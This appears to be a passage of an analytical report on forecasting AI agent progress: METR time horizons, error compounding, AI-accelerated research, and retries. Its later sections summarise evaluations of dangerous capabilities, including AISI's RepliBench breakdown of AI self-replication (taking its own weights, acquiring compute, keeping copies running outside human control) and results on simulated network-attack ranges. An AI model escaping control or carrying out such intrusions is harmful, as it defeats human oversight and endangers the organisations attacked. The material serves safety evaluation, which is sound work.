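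From two grades a year apart, we can see the direction of change but can't estimate a doubling time or tell whether judgment is one year behind coding or ten. Matt Putz of METR expects trends to remain difficult to establish on tasks that are hard to verify. Developers also find it harder to use reinforcement learning on tasks where success is vague or takes months to confirm. Choosing a research direction is that kind of task, so the benchmark's growth rate is least likely to carry over to it.

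## Does near-perfect reliability imply faster-than-exponential growth?

Near-perfect reliability does not by itself imply faster-than-exponential growth. In the horizon formula, task length increases without limit as per-step reliability approaches 1, but the formula relates the horizon only to the error rate, not to time. How fast horizons grow over time depends on how quickly developers reduce the error rate.

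Suppose an agent gets 1% of steps wrong and developers halve that rate in the first year. If they halve it again every year, the horizon doubles every year, which is exponential growth. If the rate instead keeps falling by half a percentage point a year, it reaches zero at the end of the second year. The horizon is then proportional to 1/(t* − t), where t* is the date the error rate reaches zero, so the horizon becomes infinite at t*. Progress could also slow, with each halving taking twice as long as the one before. The table gives the 50% horizon in steps for all three paths.

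| Time | Error rate halves every year | Error rate falls in a straight line | Each halving takes twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 69 | 69 | 69 |
| 6 months | 98 | 92 | 104 |
| 1 year | 138 | 138 | 138 |
| 18 months | 196 | 277 | 173 |
| 21 months | 233 | 554 | 190 |
| 2 years | 277 | infinite | 208 |

After 21 months, the agent gets more than 99.6% of steps right on all three paths, so near-perfect reliability is compatible with accelerating, steady or slowing growth. Early measurements would not do much to distinguish the paths either, because at six months the horizon is shortest on the path where it is heading for infinity.

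The straight line comes from assuming that a benchmark score keeps rising by a few points a year until it reaches 100%. If the score instead follows an S-shaped logistic curve, the error rate falls by a roughly constant proportion each year as the score nears 100%, so the horizon grows exponentially.

Milder acceleration can also make task length infinite in a finite time. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take ten times as long as the first. In the straight-line case, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and all of them together take twice as long as the first.

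### Arguments for acceleration

Kwa and colleagues point out that an artificial general intelligence with a success rate of at least X% on every task human experts can complete would, by definition, have an infinite X% horizon. If anyone ever builds such a system, the long-run trend must be faster than exponential. They add that the system would not be all-powerful, since it might still fail at tasks that no person can do.

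An agent with a per-step error rate above zero can still have the same chance of success on tasks of any length, as long as it fixes its mistakes faster than they spread and none of them are irreversible.

The argument is sound, but it implies very little about growth over the next few years. The horizon could double every seven months until someone deploys a system with an infinite horizon, then jump. An infinite horizon at one success rate also implies nothing about the horizon at higher rates. For example, a system that completes 60% of tasks at every length has an infinite 50% horizon but no 80% horizon.

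Matching ordinary professionals would not be enough, either. A system that equalled METR's human participants would have a horizon of about 90 minutes. METR paid those participants for up to eight hours per task and expected their horizon to be about eight hours. Kwa and colleagues consider the 90-minute figure artificially low, because the payment scheme rewarded people for guessing quickly or giving up early.

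AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, relies on a different argument, that each doubling needs fewer new skills than the last. Someone who can run a two-month project probably has little left to learn before running a four-month one. Kwa and colleagues give a reason to expect a change at around one month of work (167 hours). New employees begin to finish onboarding at about that point, so an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to learn the background to a job as an employee does. That ability alone could make many longer tasks feasible at once.

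In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt found a similar argument plausible, but expected the effect to be slight over the following two years and larger later. He also thought horizons would stop meaning much once the 80% horizon passed a month.

The acceleration may have begun on some kinds of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that 50% horizons are already growing faster than exponentially on well-specified software tasks that an agent can do entirely from the command line. The repair argument applies here, because mistakes are easiest to repair on such tasks. An agent can keep testing and revising, and several AIs can write separate sets of tests, so a bad decision rarely ruins the work. The same post says that on many other tasks AIs make poor judgments and have trouble recognising them.

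### Arguments against it

The last errors may be the hardest to remove. Developers can fix the most common kinds of failure first, leaving rarer ones that provide fewer examples to learn from. Suppose the frequency of each kind falls with the square of its rank, so that the tenth most common is a hundredth as frequent as the first. Fixing the N most common kinds then leaves an error rate roughly proportional to 1/N, so doubling the horizon means fixing as many new kinds as developers have already fixed. If they fix a constant number each year, the horizon grows only linearly. For it to keep growing exponentially, the number they fix each year must grow exponentially too.

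Growing investment may have allowed them to do that. Kwa and colleagues report that the computing power used to train the most impressive language models grew at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2 and early 2025. They expected limits on computing power to slow the growth of horizons somewhat, but they also expected more work on algorithms to partly make up for this.

Longer tasks may also need new skills, such as coordinating with other people or noticing after three months that the plan was wrong. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty is flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but it climbs again after that, so their finding doesn't support a steady decline in the number of new skills per doubling of task length. Difficulty may flatten again at a month or a year, but METR has too few tasks of that length to tell.

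Finally, some failures may be impossible to prevent, for instance because a request is ambiguous or a supplier goes out of business. If the agent on the straight-line path also has a 0.05% chance per step of such a failure, its horizon still accelerates at first but levels off just below 1,400 steps. An analyst who saw only the first 21 months could easily extrapolate to an infinite horizon, even though growth would stop a few months later.

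### What the measured horizons show

In METR's 2025 comparison, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which is strong evidence against the straight-line path. A hyperbola through GPT-2's horizon of two seconds and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's of 50 minutes would have reached infinity about a day and a half after the latter model's release. It would also have given GPT-4 a horizon of six seconds, but METR measured three and a half minutes.

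Milder acceleration is much harder to rule out. The next table shows several curves that pass through the same two measurements, extended to November 2026.

| Reduction in time from one doubling to the next | Horizon in November 2026 | Date of infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None (exponential) | 7 hours | never |
| 5% | 20 hours | 2033 |
| 7% | 41 hours | 2030 |
| 10% | about 320 hours | early 2028 |
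| 50% (straight-line errors) | already infinite | February 2025 |

The leading models' actual horizon was about 40 hours, close to the 7% curve. This match is weak evidence for the curve, because anyone can find a percentage that fits after the fact, and METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. A single change of pace would explain the result equally well, with horizons doubling about every seven months until early 2025 and a little under every four months after that.

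Another year of data might not settle the question. At METR's November pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would be about 400 hours in November 2027, compared with about 1,070 on the 7% curve. METR's uncertainty about the pace gives a range of about 220 to 2,100 hours, which includes both figures.

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* fitted eight curves to four measures of AI ability, including METR's horizon, and tested how well each curve predicted later models. Progress on three of the measures had sped up since 2023. Two straight lines fitted those three best, one for models that answer without reasoning first and another, two to three times as steep, for models that reason. METR's horizons were on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means exponential growth. This result favours a switch from one exponential to a faster one, probably because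 of the new training methods, over growth that keeps accelerating.

Epoch AI also found that several accelerating curves fit nearly as well, and it could not determine a precise growth rate. One of these curves was a hyperbola, but Epoch AI fitted it to the logarithm of the horizon. That curve grows far faster than 1/(t* − t), so the test did not cover the straight-line path. The fourth measure had not accelerated at all. It came from WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to write working code and no outside tools.

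Horizons don't seem to have lengthened by a similar factor at every success rate, as they should have if vanishing errors were behind the faster growth. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, a year apart, the 50% horizon grew 12-fold and the 80% horizon less than fivefold. In the discussion of *METR Time Horizons*, one reader noticed that Opus 4.6's 80% result lay roughly on the straight line through earlier models, while its 50% result had caused great excitement. Noise in the 50% estimate could explain part of the gap, as could improvements that mainly help with long tasks, such as better repair.

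### The record of AI 2027

GPT-5 provided an early test of AI 2027's horizon curve in August 2025. A forum user, tdko, pointed out that the faster-than-exponential line on AI 2027's chart reached an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, up from 20 for the previous best models. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.5, released late that year, reached 32 and 27 minutes.

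METR later found a mistake in its fitting procedure that had lowered such figures, but by far too little to explain a sevenfold miss. The miss is strong evidence against that particular line, but much weaker evidence against a curve that bends upwards later.

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, have also compared its wider predictions with events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated in February that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75%, and by August the AI Futures Project put it at 70 to 90%.

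AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027 had. A large part of the change came from lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. Three months later, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. His forecast was for an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, partly because of METR's new task suite.

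In August 2026 the group stopped relying mainly on time horizons. It was unsure which horizon would mean full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would. It also found that people disagreed strongly about how much faster than exponentially horizons would grow, and that the assumption used could change the forecast enormously.

Its preferred method now starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI made them twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that full automation corresponded to a 20-fold speed-up. At that rate, the gain takes 21 months to grow from 1 to 19, which puts full automation at about May 2028. This calculation assumes ordinary exponential growth, although the group expects the real trend to be somewhat faster.

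### AI that speeds up AI research

Horizons could also grow faster than exponentially because better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. This feedback doesn't depend on the horizon formula, and it could accelerate progress even on abilities unrelated to long tasks. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues thought substantial automation of AI research was likely once horizons reached tens of hours. Horizons reached that range in 2026.

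The most detailed outside study of this effect so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

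The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

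METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but thought other factors had contributed in late 2025. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR found AI could not yet contribute highly significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

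Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in pace. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out. But those models were the newest points on the chart, and a few new points can easily change a slope.

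Doubling the overall pace of progress takes a much larger increase in the speed of research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates that if computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast, because they are only one source of progress alongside computing power. Researchers also need computing power to run experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easiest ideas are found first. Anthropic's staff informally reported a 12-fold speed-up, which is consistent with this estimate, but people are poor judges of their own productivity.

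A single doubling of the pace would only make the exponential steeper. Growth stays faster than exponential only if the pace keeps rising, which gets harder as the easy ideas run out. Cotra's calculation implies that AI's contribution must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. If it grows faster than needed for that, her simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

The AI Futures Project's forecasters changed their minds quickly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's figures to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts its contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their August model gave a speedup that large less than a 4% chance by November. They now all expect AI to replace human AI researchers at some point in 2027. Although the scenario overestimated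 horizons, it underestimated AI's effect on research if METR is right.

The new forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry in September to slow down. Lifland and colleagues also say that METR's assessment influenced them more than any other source, so their forecasts depend heavily on evidence that the public cannot see.

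The assessment still helps separate the two mechanisms, because a capability index isn't measured in hours. Near-perfect reliability could make horizons rise sharply while the index rose at a steady rate, whereas faster research should speed up both. METR's horizon data are too imprecise to show whether horizon growth has sped up. If all developers together had sped up 1.4-fold, a doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months) would have fallen to about 94 days (3.1 months). Both are within METR's November interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months.

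## How long does a fixed task take to go from rare to routine success?

A doubling time describes how fast the longest feasible task grows. Someone with a particular job in mind, such as moving a company's records to a new database, wants to know how long agents will take to go from rare to routine success at that job. Here, rare means a 10% chance of success in a single attempt, and routine means a 90% chance. Both cut-offs are arbitrary, and many employers would want better than 90%.

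### From success rates to months

The conversion needs the number of times the horizon must double for success to rise from 10% to 90%, multiplied by the doubling time. Under a constant hazard, success on a task of length t is 2^(−t/H), so a success rate of s requires a horizon of

H = t × ln(2) / −ln(s)

Dividing the horizon needed for 90% by the horizon needed for 10% cancels t and leaves

ln(0.1) / ln(0.9) = 21.9

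For a task of any length, the horizon must grow 22-fold, which means the error rate must fall 22-fold. The horizon must therefore double 4.4 times (log₂ 21.9). This takes 16 months at the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues estimated in November 2026, and 31 months at the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025.

METR's logistic curve gives a slower answer. Each doubling of the horizon raises the logarithm of the odds of success by β, which METR puts at roughly 0.6 on average for its original tasks. Going from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 9 to 1 is an 81-fold rise, so the number of doublings is

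ln(81) / 0.6 = 7.3

or 26 months at the faster pace and 51 at the slower one. The table adds a Weibull curve with a κ of 0.6, and two other changes in success.

| Change in success | Curve | Doublings | Months, if each takes 3.6 | Months, if each takes 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 90% | Constant hazard | 4.4 | 16 | 31 |
| | Logistic | 7.3 | 26 | 51 |
| | Weibull | 7.4 | 27 | 52 |
| 1% to 50% | Constant hazard | 2.7 | 10 | 19 |
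| | Logistic | 7.7 | 28 | 54 |
| | Weibull | 4.6 | 16 | 32 |
| 50% to 99% | Constant hazard | 6.1 | 22 | 43 |
| | Logistic | 7.7 | 28 | 54 |
| | Weibull | 10.2 | 37 | 71 |

The logistic and Weibull curves give nearly the same time for going from 10% to 90% success, but different times for going from 1% to 50% and from 50% to 99%. Under the constant-hazard and Weibull curves, the change from 50% to 99% takes more than twice as long as the change from 1% to 50%. Under the logistic curve, the two take equally long because the curve is symmetrical.

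All of these figures assume that the horizon keeps doubling at the same pace and that each new model's success curve keeps the same shape, shifted towards longer tasks. Task length cancels out, so the figures don't depend on an accurate measurement of the horizon itself. This helps because ErnestScribbler found the doubling time much more robust than the horizons. A 10% error in the doubling time would change the 16-month figure by less than two months.

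The pace differs far more between fields. In its 2025 comparison, METR found a doubling time of about three months on a set of competition mathematics problems and about 20 months for Tesla's self-driving system. At the slower pace, and with a constant hazard, Tesla's system would take more than seven years to go from completing a given drive without a failure 10% of the time to completing it 90% of the time.

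### Fast doubling on a flat curve

A short doubling time does not guarantee quick progress on a given task. On a logistic curve with doubling time D, the time needed is

months = (rise in log-odds) × D / β

so a flat curve, with a small β, can cancel out a fast pace. The published horizons for Claude Opus 4.6, at 50% and 80% success, imply a β of about 0.41. With that slope, the change from 10% to 90% takes 10.7 doublings, or 38 months at the November pace. METR's correction for errors in human times brings the slope back to between 0.54 and 0.60, so much of the apparent delay may come from badly timed tasks.

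*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found a much flatter curve of success against task length. People with experience of the work rated answers from 41 models on more than 6,000 text-based tasks taken from a US government catalogue of occupations. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. The log-odds of success were only 0.27 lower for tasks ten times as long, which is 0.08 per doubling, or about a seventh of METR's slope.

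Mertens and colleagues put the doubling time for task length at 2.7 months, which is faster than METR's November figure. Yet by the formula above, a class of such tasks would take about 12 years to go from 10% to 90% success. In their direct measurements, success on tasks of an hour and a half also rose slowly, from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025, and the failure rate halved only every 2.2 to 2.8 years. They call this a rising tide, as opposed to a crashing wave, which takes a group of tasks from near-certain failure to near-certain success in a short time. If the trend continues, they project success rates of 88 to 97% by 2030, but only because success rates were already high when they started measuring.

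The slope may be flat because of the kind of work tested. Mertens and colleagues suggest that the slope could depend on how many steps in a task rely on one another, and a long written answer need not contain many more such steps than a short one. Differences in raters' standards would also flatten the curve. The results are therefore weak evidence of how an agent would perform when debugging a large program, where each step depends on earlier ones. Mertens and colleagues found no statistically detectable effect of task length on success in about half of the job families they studied. A horizon is meaningless for such work, and forecasters would do better to track the success rate itself.

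One of their results does support the conversion. Leading models from 2025 had almost the same slope as those from 2023 and 2024, and did better by a similar amount at every length. But larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on short tasks, so assuming a fixed shape seems safer when comparing successive generations than when comparing model sizes.

### A test on OpenAI's records

OpenAI's records of its own agents allow a rough test because they track the same bands of task length over time. EconoTimes reports that unaided success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. If the hazard is constant, the horizon grew by a factor of ln(0.23) / ln(0.46) = 1.89 in those seven months. That is 0.92 doublings, or a doubling time of 7.6 months. On the logistic curve, the log-odds rose by 1.05, which corresponds to 1.75 doublings and a doubling time of 4.0 months.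 For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the same two calculations give doubling times of 7.3 and 3.3 months.

The same records help to choose between the curves. Tasks in the longer band are about twice as long as those in the shorter one, so the gap in log-odds between the bands estimates β. The gap was 0.69 in March and 0.46 in October, averaging 0.58, very close to METR's 0.6. A constant hazard fits the two bands badly, so the four-month answer is more believable. It is also close to the pace on METR's tasks, although the mix of jobs that researchers delegated may have changed.

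The choice of curve matters less if one extrapolates success on the two-to-four-hour tasks directly, without using the horizon. On the logistic curve, the log-odds of success were rising by 0.15 a month, so going from 10% to 90% would take 29 months. Under a constant hazard, with its own slower doubling time, it would take 34 months. Success on these tasks would reach 90% around February 2028 on the logistic curve and around August 2028 under a constant hazard. Neither date allows for impossible requests, which could keep the rate below 90% permanently. The table's estimates of 16 and 26 months differ mostly because the table applies one doubling time to both curves. An evaluator who cares about one kind of task can avoid this problem by measuring success on that task repeatedly.

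### Why a single task can flip faster than its class

Suppose ten tasks each take people four hours, and every three months AI agents switch overnight from always failing one more of them to always completing it. The average success rate across the ten tasks reaches 10% when the first task switches and 90% when the ninth does, two years later. This gradual rise in the average doesn't show how sudden the change is for someone who needs just one of the tasks.

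METR's repeated runs of GPT-5 showed that real tasks lie somewhere between sudden and gradual. Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model allows for this by giving every task its own difficulty, which the time a human needs only partly predicts. Averaging over easy and hard tasks makes the curve for a whole class flatter than the curve for any single task. In Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), switching between a typical task and the average over tasks changes the 80% horizon about tenfold, which is a year of progress at the November pace.

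Zhao's estimates from repeated runs give a rough idea of how quickly a single task goes from rare to routine success. In that model, each doubling of the horizon divides the accumulated risk on a task by 2ᵏ, where k is the shape of the task's own success curve. The median estimate for leading models on METR's enlarged suite corresponds to a k of about 1.9, so each doubling cuts the risk nearly fourfold instead of twofold. The necessary 22-fold cut then takes 2.3 doublings, or about eight months at the November pace. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with real people, the median for all models gave 3.5 doublings, or just over a year. Both figures assume that improving the model has exactly the same effect on success as shortening the task. The true change is slower if runs of the same task tend to fail together for an outside reason, such as a faulty server.

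Agents also improve in jumps, because developers release new models at intervals. Taken at face value, the improvement from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 that surprised Cotra would raise the success rate on a single task with a k of 1.9 from 10% to about 67%.

### Some recorded histories

METR's published time horizons can be used to estimate how success on one-hour tasks has changed. With a slope of 0.6, GPT-4 would have completed about 8% of them in March 2023. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about half in February 2025, and Opus 4.6 completed a little over 80% a year later. After almost three years, success was no longer rare but not yet routine by the definition used here. Opus 4.6 would have reached 90% if its curve had been as steep as METR's average.

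Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are barely harder for AI within a range that includes 4 to 15 minutes. As the horizon grew from 4 minutes to 15, a forecaster using the conversion table would have expected two doublings' worth of improvement, but by their estimates success rates changed unusually little at every task length.

Benchmarks have gone from low to high scores at very different speeds.

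| Benchmark | Early score | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 7%, March 2021 | 95%, September 2024 | 42 months |
| SWE-bench (software repair) | 2%, October 2023 | 81%, November 2025 | 25 months |
| AIME 2024 (a harder mathematics contest) | 12%, May 2024 | 97%, December 2024 | 7 months |

The later MATH score comes from a 500-problem sample, and the later SWE-bench score comes from a version that leaves out faulty tasks, so the two scores in each of those rows do not cover exactly the same questions. The contest scores, from OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, rose faster than any row of the conversion table implies. Between those two models, OpenAI began training models to reason at length before answering. A doubling time averages over such changes of method and cannot predict when the next one will come. The list also favours benchmarks on which scores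 rose quickly, because a benchmark on which models still score 5% has no second date to report.

### What retries do

An agent that may try a task many times can succeed much earlier. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

A task with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 90% chance in 229. If the chance per attempt is 10%, reaching 90% takes 22 attempts. This matches the 22-fold fall in the error rate under a constant hazard, because both numbers come from ln(0.1) / ln(0.9). Someone who can make 22 attempts today therefore has the same 90% chance of success that a single attempt would offer in 16 months, or in 26 months if the logistic curve is right.

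This works only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. A program can check a formal mathematical proof almost perfectly, but few tasks can be checked that reliably. Suppose an agent succeeds 1% of the time and its checker accepts every correct result and 5% of wrong ones. If the agent stops at the first result that passes, that result is right only 17% of the time. For 90% of accepted results to be right, the checker could accept no more than about one in every 900 wrong results.

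Failures must also do little damage. If each failed attempt has a 2% chance of destroying the only copy of the data, an agent with a 1% success rate per attempt will finish the job before destroying the data about a third of the time, even with unlimited attempts.

Finally, the failures must not all have the same cause. If an agent with a 1% success rate has a 1% chance on every task, 100 independent attempts at each task raise the rate to 63%, but they leave it at 1% if the agent always solves one task in a hundred and never solves the rest. Near its horizon, GPT-5 always solved about a third of tasks and never solved another third. If it had an even chance on each of the rest, ten attempts per task would raise its success rate from 50% to 67%, and further attempts would not raise it beyond that. With an even chance on every task, ten independent attempts would have raised it to 99.9%.

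Recurring tasks must succeed every time, which delays routine use. In the fits that Zhao cites, reaching a 50% chance of four successes in a row takes about 1.25 more doublings than reaching a 50% chance of one. An agent would reach that level roughly four and a half months later at the November pace, and almost nine months later at the older pace.

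## How far do agents get along dangerous chains of steps?

Harmful tasks, like other long tasks, become harder to complete as the number of steps grows. An AI system that kept itself running without its developers would need money, computing power and working copies of itself. An intruder in a company's network has to get into one machine, gain more access and move to other machines before reaching anything valuable. If a failure at any stage ends the attempt, an agent that handles most stages well may still never finish. A test that scores only the final result can't distinguish that agent from one that fails at the start, so evaluators also test stages separately or count how many the agent completes.

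### The parts of self-replication

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a test of whether AI systems could copy themselves across the internet. For AISI's *RepliBench*, researchers adapted fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from an outcome and work back to everything it requires. They identified four necessary abilities:

- getting hold of the model's own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
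- obtaining money or computing power
- installing a working copy on new machines
- keeping that copy running and out of human control.

The researchers divided these abilities into 20 families of tasks and tested seven models in sealed environments. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine families when given the hardest versions. This is a low standard, because an even chance over ten independent attempts requires only a 6.7% chance of success per attempt. An agent with an even chance of succeeding at each of the four abilities within ten attempts would get through all four about 6% of the time.

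Every model failed an identity check of the kind banks use. Because the success rates of the steps are multiplied together, a zero on that check makes the success rate zero for any chain that includes it. AISI concluded that a few key tasks were limiting the models, including identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running. It expected the identity check to become easier soon, because image generators had improved since the test. A human accomplice could also have removed that obstacle immediately. Some models noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, so not every failure showed a lack of ability.

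AISI tested the components separately, so a model that passed them all might still fail to replicate. Each test starts from a clean state, whereas in a real attempt a mistake in setting up one machine could make the next stage fail. In AISI's results from July to September 2025, published that December, the five best models were still strongest at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and weakest at the later ones. Those results are too old to show what late-2026 models can do.

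### Thirty-two steps through a company network

AISI tests agents on complete network attacks, from first step to last, in simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and 32 steps between initial reconnaissance and full control of the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours, or about 38 minutes per step. The agent starts with access to the network, gets no human help, and can use up to 100 million tokens.

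The table combines results from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). GPT-5.5's average comes from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

| Model | Date | Average steps completed | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | roughly 11 | none |
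| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | about 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | – | 6 of 10 |

The figure for Opus 4.5 is approximate. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), that model got about as far as GLM-5.2, whose average progress stalled after step 11. (Anyone can download an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2.)

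The average number of steps completed rose by five or six with each advance, but no agent completed every step in a run until April 2026. Counting only complete runs would have hidden the earlier progress, much as all-or-nothing scoring hides progress on long answers.

### Does this look like compounding?

The overall pattern is what the pⁿ formula predicts, but the numbers fit less well. If every step is equally reliable and any failure ends the run, the average number of steps completed is

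p(1 − pⁿ) / (1 − p)

An average of 16 steps out of 32 implies a per-step reliability of 95.3%, which would produce a complete run 22% of the time.

The opposite assumption is that failures never end a run. The agent retries each step until it works, with the same small chance of success on every try, and stops only when it runs out of tokens. This assumption is at least partly realistic, since AISI found that models kept making progress as their token budgets grew.

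| Average steps | Complete runs if any failure ends the run | Complete runs if failures only use up tokens | Actual complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 8% | practically zero | none |
| 16 | 22% | practically zero | 0 of 10 |
| 22 | 46% | 3% | 6 of 20 |

The results fall between two predictions. If any failure ended the run, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 should have had about 11 complete runs in total, with about a 3% chance of six or fewer. If failures only used up tokens, the three models should probably have had one at most.

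Mythos Preview's results suggest that some steps were much harder than others. Three of its runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, hardly further than Opus 4.6. This could happen if a hard stretch a little past the middle stopped most runs, and the runs that got through it usually finished. AISI could check this by counting how many runs stopped at each step.

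GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's tests of single skills and kept pace with it on the range until step 11, then fell behind. AISI notes that such a stall could mean that the model lacks the skill for a particular step or that it plans and carries out long tasks poorly.

Irregular, a security company, has tested both single skills and whole operations. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives these average success rates.

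| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks: attacking networks | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting weaknesses | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |

Compounding could explain GPT-5.6 Sol's results, since an agent that completes each stage 85% of the time would complete eight in a row 27% of the time. It can't be the whole explanation for GPT-6 Astra, which was perfect on two of the three kinds of single task but still failed 41% of the time on scenarios. The scenarios also test planning and recovery from failures, which the short tasks mostly leave out. A failure rate of 2 or 3% per stage could go unnoticed in a set of only 22 short tasks, yet cause many long runs to fail. Weakness at avoiding detection doesn't explain the difference between the models, because that skill hardly changed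 while success on scenarios doubled.

### Bottleneck steps

Suppose an agent is 99% reliable on each of 31 steps in a 32-step task but can't do step 20 at all. It completes 17 steps on average and never finishes. An analyst who assumed all steps were equally difficult would infer from that average a per-step reliability of about 96% and expect the agent to finish about a quarter of its runs. If a new model can do step 20 as reliably as the others, the average rises to 27 steps and the agent finishes 72% of its runs.

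If the steps were equally difficult, the error rate would have to fall about fourfold to reach the same final success rate. That is two doublings of the horizon, or about seven months at METR's November pace. A single release can add a missing skill, which would give much less warning.

Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, is an example of how a bottleneck can mislead evaluators. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed it because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections, so its failure was little evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment. By May, the later version had completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

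The most abrupt change so far came on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. AISI took five months to design, build and secure the network of a simulated research company, and planted no route for an attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as all 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and all 11 that finished for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

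A steady fall in the error rate does not easily explain this. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs, which implies a true success rate above 76%, at 95% confidence. If GPT-5.6 Sol had a dozen attempts, its rate was probably below 22%. Under a constant hazard, going from 22% to 76% requires the error rate to fall 5.5-fold, which would take about nine months at METR's November pace. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July, and AISI published results from another test of GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, less than three months later.

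A new skill seems a better explanation. The Astra models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. But GPT-5.6 Sol may have had some of this skill, since AISI thought it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

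### Time horizons for cyber tasks

Several groups have applied METR's method to offensive cybersecurity. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, used five benchmarks whose tasks take experts between half a second and 25 hours. A later study by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, involved ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

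| Study | Horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | 6 minutes at 50% success (best models) | about 5 months |
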